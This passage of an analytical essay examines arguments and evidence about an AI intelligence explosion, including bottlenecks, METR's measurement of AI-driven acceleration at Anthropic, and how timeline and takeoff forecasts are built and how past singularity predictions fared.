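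He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, and there are other reasons for caution. METR's tasks have clear goals and known completion times, so they are not a representative sample of researchers' work. The estimate also depends on the fitted curve holding for projects far longer than any METR has timed. The more useful result is probably that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

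Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this bottleneck in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* Suppose a company's computers can run 100 experiments a month, each a hundredth the size of its largest training run. If small experiments remain informative as models improve, better algorithms will reduce the computing each one needs, and the company can run many more. But if experiments must stay at a hundredth of the largest run, better algorithms don't help, because they enlarge the experiments and the largest run equally. The company can then run only 100 experiments a month, however many automated researchers it has.

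Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from no substitution between researchers and computing to easy substitution. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, and a large automated workforce might get better at it, but small experiments may provide little information about what works at the largest scale.

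Data could also run short, since the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly got round this in mathematics and programming, where they can train models on problems with checkable answers. AI research has many such problems but biology has fewer, so an explosion in AI research might not bring nearly as fast progress in medicine.

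The length of training runs is another limit, though developers can keep improving a finished model without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much such workarounds could help.

### Physical limits

Thorstad next objects that growth stops when it reaches physical limits or runs out of resources. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

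These are good reasons to doubt that AI could rapidly improve its own hardware. They apply much less to software, which runs on chips that companies already own. Software must eventually reach physical limits too, so the disagreement is about how much AI can improve before then.

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 8.5 doublings of software quality, or a 360-fold improvement. Thorstad suspects that there may not be much room left for improvement, since computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on a benchmark has recently fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips account for some of this, and savings on a benchmark may not carry over to research, but the field does not look close to its limits.

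### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

A more AI-specific objection is that huge increases in inputs have produced only modest increases in performance. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved by roughly the same amount each year. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence grew in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would believe.

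But whether performance looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about ten each time. The two descriptions are equally correct, and intelligence has no natural unit that would give us a reason to prefer one.

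Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a plausible measure that did grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is a reasonable candidate, since it has doubled about every seven months or faster since 2019. It is also more relevant here than a measure of abstract intelligence, because companies want AI that can take on longer research projects. But it does not fully resolve his objection. Much of its growth came from exponential growth in computing, which would stop contributing in an explosion driven by software alone. His doubt also applies to the equations, because a twofold improvement in software may not be equivalent to having twice as many researchers.

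### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also argues that the two leading philosophical defences of the singularity hypothesis are too weak to overcome his objections. David Chalmers (2010) relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported it by observing that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing invented a computer while the average person invents nothing important.

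Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the relationship holds through many rounds of improvement. He adds that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably cleverer than he was but designed no computers. Both criticisms seem correct. Estimates of r are a much better basis for the argument than Turing's example, because they cover years of research and measure output directly. But that period is also limited, so the estimates cannot show that r would stay above 1 while AI improved a thousandfold.

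Nick Bostrom gives a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence*, where he calculates the speed of AI improvement as the design effort going into AI divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but inadequate. For example, he accepts that training an AI system on the whole Library of Congress would surely help, but points out that humanity already has the library and is not superintelligent. He thinks other suggestions, such as a single brilliant software insight, merely restate the hope of an explosion.

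Bostrom gets an explosion from his equation by assuming that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence (the case p = 2). On his numbers, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. He justifies the assumption by supposing that computing capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort rose eighteenfold.

Thorstad is right about the history, but correcting it changes less than he suggests. With r at about 5, and no duplication of effort between researchers, p falls only from 2 to about 1.8. His conclusion that Bostrom's model would not support even exponential growth follows only if he adds his earlier premise that intelligence lags far behind hardware. Over those decades the research effort needed per doubling of transistors rose, while the effort needed per additional transistor fell enormously. Whether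 recalcitrance rose or fell therefore again depends on the scale, that is, on whether a doubling of hardware counts as one more unit of intelligence or as twice as much.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Thorstad could find little direct evidence about AI improving AI because hardly any existed in 2024, but there is now a good deal. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated the second figure by sorting its work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it took, and rating how far AI had automated it. The company has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

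OpenAI reports using AI to help with work in nearly every part of the company, including training future models. Google reports using it for almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. These statements show that the practice is widespread, but not how much of the work AI does. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

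None of these shares measures how much faster AI is improving. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code. If the engineers write as much as they used to, AI adds four lines for each of theirs, and the company produces five times as much code, some of it of little value. But the company may also produce the same amount as before, with its engineers typing much less and reviewing more. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, guessed that even a 90% share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of very low value.

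The volume of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

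The share of tasks has the same problem. If AI did 26% of the work without taking up any staff time, and staff spent the time they saved on the rest, they would finish everything in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true figure could be lower if people have to correct the AI's mistakes, or higher if AI also helps with the other 74%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training runs, from research. Even if AI automated most of the engineering, the company's progress might still be limited by how quickly people come up with good research ideas.

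Making researchers faster speeds up overall progress by less, since researchers also wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers' labour would have to become five times faster to double overall progress, while Anthropic had suggested around forty times.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are not very reliable either. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, some of the same developers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, though both results were compatible with no effect. The true benefit may well have been larger, because the study lost some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR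 (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

It is better to measure progress itself. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

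METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

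A ratio like this is sensitive to where the analyst divides the two periods. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Anthropic's spring 2026 models, shows growth increasing by a factor of 1.86 if the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.28 if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. But progress has sped up before without much help from automated researchers. The research group Epoch AI found that its index started rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of most of that earlier speedup. Still, a good new training method can evidently produce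 an acceleration of this size.

The figure might overstate the change for two other reasons. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do. The estimate also covers only tasks that a computer can grade. In separate work, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A decision about which research direction to pursue for the next six months is harder to check. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, relay METR's own warning that progress on such "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much.

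The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. If they were right, progress only doubled while their productivity rose twelvefold. They were probably exaggerating somewhat, and time spent waiting for experiments explains part of the remaining gap.

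METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This supports the idea of an intelligence explosion less strongly than it seems to, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and Anthropic redacted the details, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

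### A faster pace or a pace that keeps rising?

If METR is right, AI is already accelerating AI research, so bottlenecks have not stopped it from helping. But a doubled pace does not yet amount to an intelligence explosion. Humans still direct most of the work, and Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The supply of computing and researchers is also growing, so the recent acceleration does not show that AI could keep progress accelerating without that growth. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

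The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such extrapolations assume that the pace of progress will keep rising, which is disputed. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles annually, to 4 times and then 8 times the old rate, they will bring fourteen. One year of faster growth at one company is consistent with either path, or with a temporary spurt that ends when the easy gains from automation run out. The evidence supports taking an AI-driven acceleration seriously as a possibility, but its size and length are unknown, and estimating them depends mostly on efficiency and experiment data that AI companies have not published.

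## How are timeline and takeoff forecasts made, and what do they assume?

Nobody can calculate the date or speed of an AI takeoff from measured quantities alone, so every forecast mixes data with judgement. Surveys and prediction platforms collect people's judgement directly. Modellers break the question into smaller guesses, such as how much computing AGI will need or how fast AI is learning to do research, and calculate the dates that follow. Nearly all forecasters begin by choosing a threshold for AI to cross, and this choice can affect the forecast more than the data does.

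### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at six leading AI venues, and they estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Half named the years by which they thought each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching each milestone by three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

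They described the point at which AI outperforms people at everything in two ways, and put each to a different group:

- High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.
- Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116.

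Both questions came with instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption. The two dates are 69 years apart, and similar surveys in 2016 and 2022 also had gaps of more than sixty years. The dates should be close, because an occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that people in the second group first had to consider four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Some may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND largely drafted by language models, makes a similar mistake when it describes the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment.

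The wording of a question also affects forecasts that use the same definition. Sarma and colleagues put the effect at ten to fifteen years, but it was larger for high-level machine intelligence. People who named years put the 50% date at 2040, 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The organisers weighted the two forms of the question equally because they did not know which was more accurate.

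A survey of this kind makes no assumption about how AI will improve, but the fitted curves assume that the forecast event will eventually happen. They are gamma distributions, in which the probability always rises to 100%. They also give probabilities for dates that the questions did not mention. The year 2116 was 93 years away, whereas the fixed dates usually stopped at 50 years, so that figure probably depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

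The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of a newer expert panel in November 2025. Its headline question concerns AI's effect on society, not the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed widely even about narrow questions. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

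### Prediction platforms

On platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, many people forecast the same question, and a scoring rule or a market rewards accuracy. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Daniel Kokotajlo's small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, cites a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold questions that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

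Forecasting platforms need questions they can settle, and nobody can look up whether AGI has arrived, so question writers substitute concrete tests. These are usually easier to pass than a broad definition of AGI, which makes the forecast dates earlier. Prediction markets on distant events also require bettors to tie up their money for years. Few do, so a rich participant with a stake in the AI industry could move the price.

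People who forecast ordinary events well may also be less reliable when forecasting AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions debated AI risk with subject experts for months, and the two groups still disagreed substantially.

A government would learn more from conditional forecasts, such as how the date would change if it restricted chip supply, but markets rarely offer these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but did much worse on conditional ones in a test about a year earlier.

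### Computing power as a yardstick

Some of the oldest forecasts compare computers with the brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted that human-level AI would arrive roughly when computers matched that rate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, and projected when a developer could afford it.

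Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, which is related to Cotra's earlier report, has four inputs: spending on training, the price of hardware, progress in algorithms, and the amount of computing that transformative AI requires. Spending and prices determine how much physical computing a developer can buy in a given year. Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so the model converts physical computing into "effective compute", the amount that a developer would have needed with older algorithms. For example, a training run of 10^26 operations counts as 10^28 if algorithms have become a hundred times more efficient. For each year, the model gives a probability that someone trains transformative AI.

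Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than she assumed, and Sarma and colleagues say that analysts who put recent trends into models like hers get central estimates around 2030.

The method assumes that enough effective compute would produce transformative AI, and that progress towards it can be measured on a single scale. The threshold on that scale is very uncertain because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several factors of ten. Each factor of ten in the threshold moves the forecast date by only a year if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but by more than three years if growth slows to a doubling each year.

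### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

Forecasters can also extend a trend in AI performance, usually METR's time horizon, without any reference to the brain. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, was nearly five hours. Reaching a working week would require three more doublings, which would take 21 months at the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025, or about 13 months at the more recent doubling time of 131 days.

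To forecast anything other than task length, forecasters have to decide which horizon would be long enough. Kokotajlo has wondered whether AI could take over a company's coding once it reliably completed one-month tasks, or only once it could complete hundred-year tasks. A hundred years is 1,200 months, so reaching the longer horizon would take about ten more doublings. At seven months per doubling, this choice alone moves the date by about six years.

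The shape of the trend is just as important. METR's original extrapolation was exponential, but the AI Futures Project prefers a steeper curve because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. With a constant doubling time of seven months, it would grow about a thousandfold in the same period, from five hours to roughly two and a half working years. Choosing the steeper curve therefore builds a finite-time singularity into the forecast, although only in this measure of AI.

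The data do not show which curve is right. Kokotajlo points out that METR seems to have timed more highly skilled people on the longer tasks, and that its curve-fitting method can shorten a system's measured horizon when the system gets better at some tasks. Longer tasks are also much more expensive to build and time. In December 2025 he worried that METR might have to give up by 2027, when it would be most useful to know whether the trend was bending upwards.

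Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tasks with automatically checkable answers are tidier than real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter research tasks than the extrapolations imply. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. This is a good reason not to read a forecast horizon as the length of project a company could hand over to AI, but a weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff, because AI could speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks.

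### Adding the feedback loop

A trend line leaves out the possibility that AI will change the trend. Tom Davidson tried to include this possibility in his influential 2023 takeoff model. He kept Cotra's way of estimating the computing that AGI requires, but divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of these tasks, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. The model's central guess is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of the tasks than to do 20% of them.

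Full automation follows soon after AI first becomes useful in research if the gap is small, but it could take much longer if the gap spans many factors of ten. Even then, the loop shortens the wait because partial automation already helps. Davidson found that the transition might take a few years instead of decades under a wide range of assumptions. His own settings gave AGI in 2040, and recent data on computing and algorithms bring that forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

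Davidson later worked with Tom Houlden on a model that has no timeline. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the simulation starts once AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast as a person, equivalent to 900 researchers for every one the company had. The model can show how fast progress might be after full automation, but it assumes that full automation happens.

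### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 and revised during 2026, combines a timeline forecast with a takeoff forecast. Its inputs are projections of the leading AI company's computing power and human staff, along with 33 parameters for which each forecaster supplies a range of plausible values. Some of these values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

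The simulation then passes several milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI can do all of the company's AI research, and chooses experiments as well as the best human researcher.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
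- Superintelligence: AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

**Coding.** The first version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so the date depended heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. Changing the one parameter that controls this shape can move the date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa.

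In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in August, the leading AI company's revenue and "coding uplift", which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They give uplift the most weight, and a simplified version of the method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

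This result is much less sensitive to the threshold than the time-horizon method's result is. If an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the date moves by less than four months. Uncertainty about current conditions matters more. The date moves to spring 2030 if the current uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and to November 2027 if the doubling time is 3.5 months. The doubling times come mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may exaggerate. If they always exaggerate by the same factor, the estimated growth could still be about right.

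Automated coding makes experiments quicker to run, but someone still has to decide which are worth running. The modellers call this skill research taste, and guess that an experiment chosen by the best researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by the median researcher. The time from Automated Coder to SAR depends on how good AI's research taste is at the start, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the extra coders.

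**A possible explosion.** After SAR, better taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. The model compares these two effects by tracking how long each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Five doublings then take about 17 months if each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, or about 45 months if each takes 1.2 times as long.

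With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, used in December 2025, the median result was close to the second case. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. But doublings became shorter in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% they shrank at least as fast as in the first case. The simulations ranged from a takeoff lasting months to an explosion that stalled until the company acquired more computing power.

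The forecasters run the model many times, drawing different parameter values from their ranges each time. Each run produces a date for every milestone, and the runs together form the timeline and the distribution of takeoff speeds. The forecasters then adjust both by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. He gave a 10% chance of reaching it by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. He also raised the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, from 43% to 60%, because the model left out automated chip design and manufacturing.

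The August revision added the training run that a company needs before it can use most software improvements. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast, as one would expect from Ord's argument about generation times.

### Fast progress without an explosion

Kwa wrote his alternative partly because he found the AI Futures Model too complicated. It has eight parameters, and its main equation extends the research equation from growth theory:

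dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and computing, and β again stands for the rising difficulty of ideas. Humans work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so their effective number is L/(1−f), which is twice L at 50% automation and 100 times L at 99%.

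The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 1 but never reaching it, so humans always do some of the work. Kwa also rules out growth faster than exponential unless computing or staff numbers grow that fast. With these deliberately cautious assumptions, his median date for 99% automation is still 2032. In most runs, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's level.

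He built the model in about 15 hours and describes the parameter values as educated guesses, so the exact dates deserve little weight. The model has no moment of full automation and no singularity, and software efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential. Even so, it predicts that AI research will change beyond recognition within a decade, so a forecaster can reject the intelligence explosion and still expect change that is very abrupt by ordinary standards.

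### The November 2026 update

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, gives the AI Futures Project's current forecasts. All the forecasters expect SAR in 2027. They now define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

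The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the forecasters infer that AI alone had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given that much acceleration by November a probability below 4%. They made several new estimates for the date of SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
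| Extend the growth in uplift that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in automation of Anthropic's research and development | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's "toy model", which assumes a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

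Several of these methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date is also fragile because it comes from a small minority of simulations, which the forecasters selected because they matched METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.3 times, which METR considers possible, the forecasters selected the wrong simulations. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, they got a later date. Some of the simple extrapolations, however, leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

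Others who take the same evidence seriously are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives SAR in 2027 a probability a little below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still think extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

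The forecasts that people quote against one another mostly have different targets and dates of origin:

| Source | Date made | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | November 2025 | AI's effect on society by 2040 | A "technology of the century" |
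| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the platform's own tests | Median about 2033 |
| METR (Kwa's model) | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | Median 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Averaging these forecasts would make little sense. An AI system could do all of a company's AI research while being unable to install electrical wiring, so SAR could arrive in 2027 and machines that outperform people at every task much later. The survey and the Metaculus figure also predate METR's November report.

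The November forecasts are also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. They estimate how soon SAR could arrive if nobody intervenes, so a government considering intervention cannot treat them as predictions of what will happen.

### The decisive point inside the forecasts

Many probabilistic forecasts still assume a decisive point. The forecaster chooses an event, such as AGI or SAR, and spreads probability over a wide range of dates for it. But the event may not matter more than what comes just before or after it.

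Sometimes the threshold is only a convenient marker. The AI Futures Model uses the same formulas before and after SAR, so progress does not jump when a simulation reaches it, and any explosion comes from the feedback loop. Similarly, thezvi says that recursive self-improvement does not begin at one fixed time, but still finds it useful to name a point by which it has clearly begun. This claim is weaker than Vinge's and allows for months of gradual change around that point.

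The loop is a stronger assumption than the threshold. Davidson's toy model gives an estimate only for the case where software can sustain an explosion by itself, so the loop always produces one. In the AI Futures Model, the loop can lead to an explosion or fizzle out, depending on guesses about research taste and the difficulty of ideas. A reported probability of fast takeoff therefore partly reflects the forecasters' beliefs about these quantities, and running more simulations will not make those beliefs more accurate.

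The feedback assumptions also link the date when AI automates coding to the speed of takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, simulations in which AI automates coding early tend to have fast takeoffs, because the same parameters make automation more powerful at both stages. If this is right, governments with the least time to prepare for takeoff would also tend to have the least time to react to it. Kokotajlo is not sure it is right, because if the necessary methods take longer to arrive, companies will have accumulated far more computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

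People can also turn a distribution back into a single date when they repeat it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. For example, someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will more likely than not come after 2030.

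The decisive-point and probabilistic framings overlap a good deal. Someone can believe in an intelligence explosion and be very unsure of its date, and a forecaster can give an explosion a 40% chance. The framings differ more clearly over the remaining 60%, in which AI may still advance very quickly, as it does in Kwa's model, but with no decisive point to plan around.

Gradualists make a different objection, that most of these models cover only what AI can do inside the company that builds it. Neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model includes how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI development. Epoch AI's GATE model does, and its median settings give AGI in 2034. An economist could accept that date, or even SAR in 2027, and still expect no major effect on employment until the 2040s.

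## How well have past predictions done?

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI takeoff before the date it names, but several older singularity dates have passed, and forecasters have results on many narrower questions about AI. Both kinds of prediction should be judged by whether the claim was clear enough to check, what happened, and what someone who acted on it would have done.

### Dated singularities

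The most precise date came from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, who in 1960 predicted a population singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and put the uncertainty in the date at about five and a half years. In their equation, a larger population grows at a faster percentage rate because people who can communicate cooperate against the limits of their environment. The equation is again dA/dt = kA^p, with p close to 2, which makes world population roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until the singularity.

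Li and colleagues observed that population was still finite a month before the date when the curve reaches infinity, and it is now a little over 8 billion. But the curve held up for a surprisingly long time. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was ahead of the curve as late as 1994. It fell behind soon afterwards, and for 2020 the curve predicted about 27 billion people, when there were fewer than 8 billion.

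Growth rates showed that von Foerster's curve was failing much earlier than total population did. The curve required growth of about 2.7% a year by 1990, but actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined. Anyone who watched only the total would have trusted the model for some twenty years after growth had dropped below what it required. A good fit also did not determine the date, since the essay *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a singularity around 2100 by choosing a different exponent.

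Von Foerster's claim was easy to check, but it assumed that population would keep growing as it had for two thousand years. He advised reducing the average family to just over two children. Birth rates did fall a long way, for many reasons. A government that had followed his advice could still defend that decision now, although knowing the exact day he predicted would not have helped it.

Good was more cautious than people tend to remember. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Nobody built one that met his definition, but a single miss cannot show that a forecast of slightly over 50% was unreasonable, because such forecasts should fail almost half the time. Good gave only one date, so his readers could not tell whether he would have been mildly or extremely surprised if none existed by 2026. An inspectorate that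 opened in 2000 because of his forecast would have had no ultraintelligent machines to inspect. Early research on how to control such machines would have been a better response to the forecast, because that work keeps its value if they arrive later than expected.

In 1993, Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, a deadline that passed unmet in 2023. He acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, so he also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005, and the window has about four years left. This second prediction is hard to score because "surprised" could mean a probability of 20% or of 1%. *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article, says Vinge predicted the event for some time before 2030, omitting both the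 2005 limit and the hedge.

Kurzweil expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which human judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He has a public bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and its written rules should produce a clear winner. His 2045 date is for the singularity itself, which, as Fisher and Severini note, he expects in the mid-2040s. That prediction will be much harder to judge because he gives no threshold that would mark the singularity's start.

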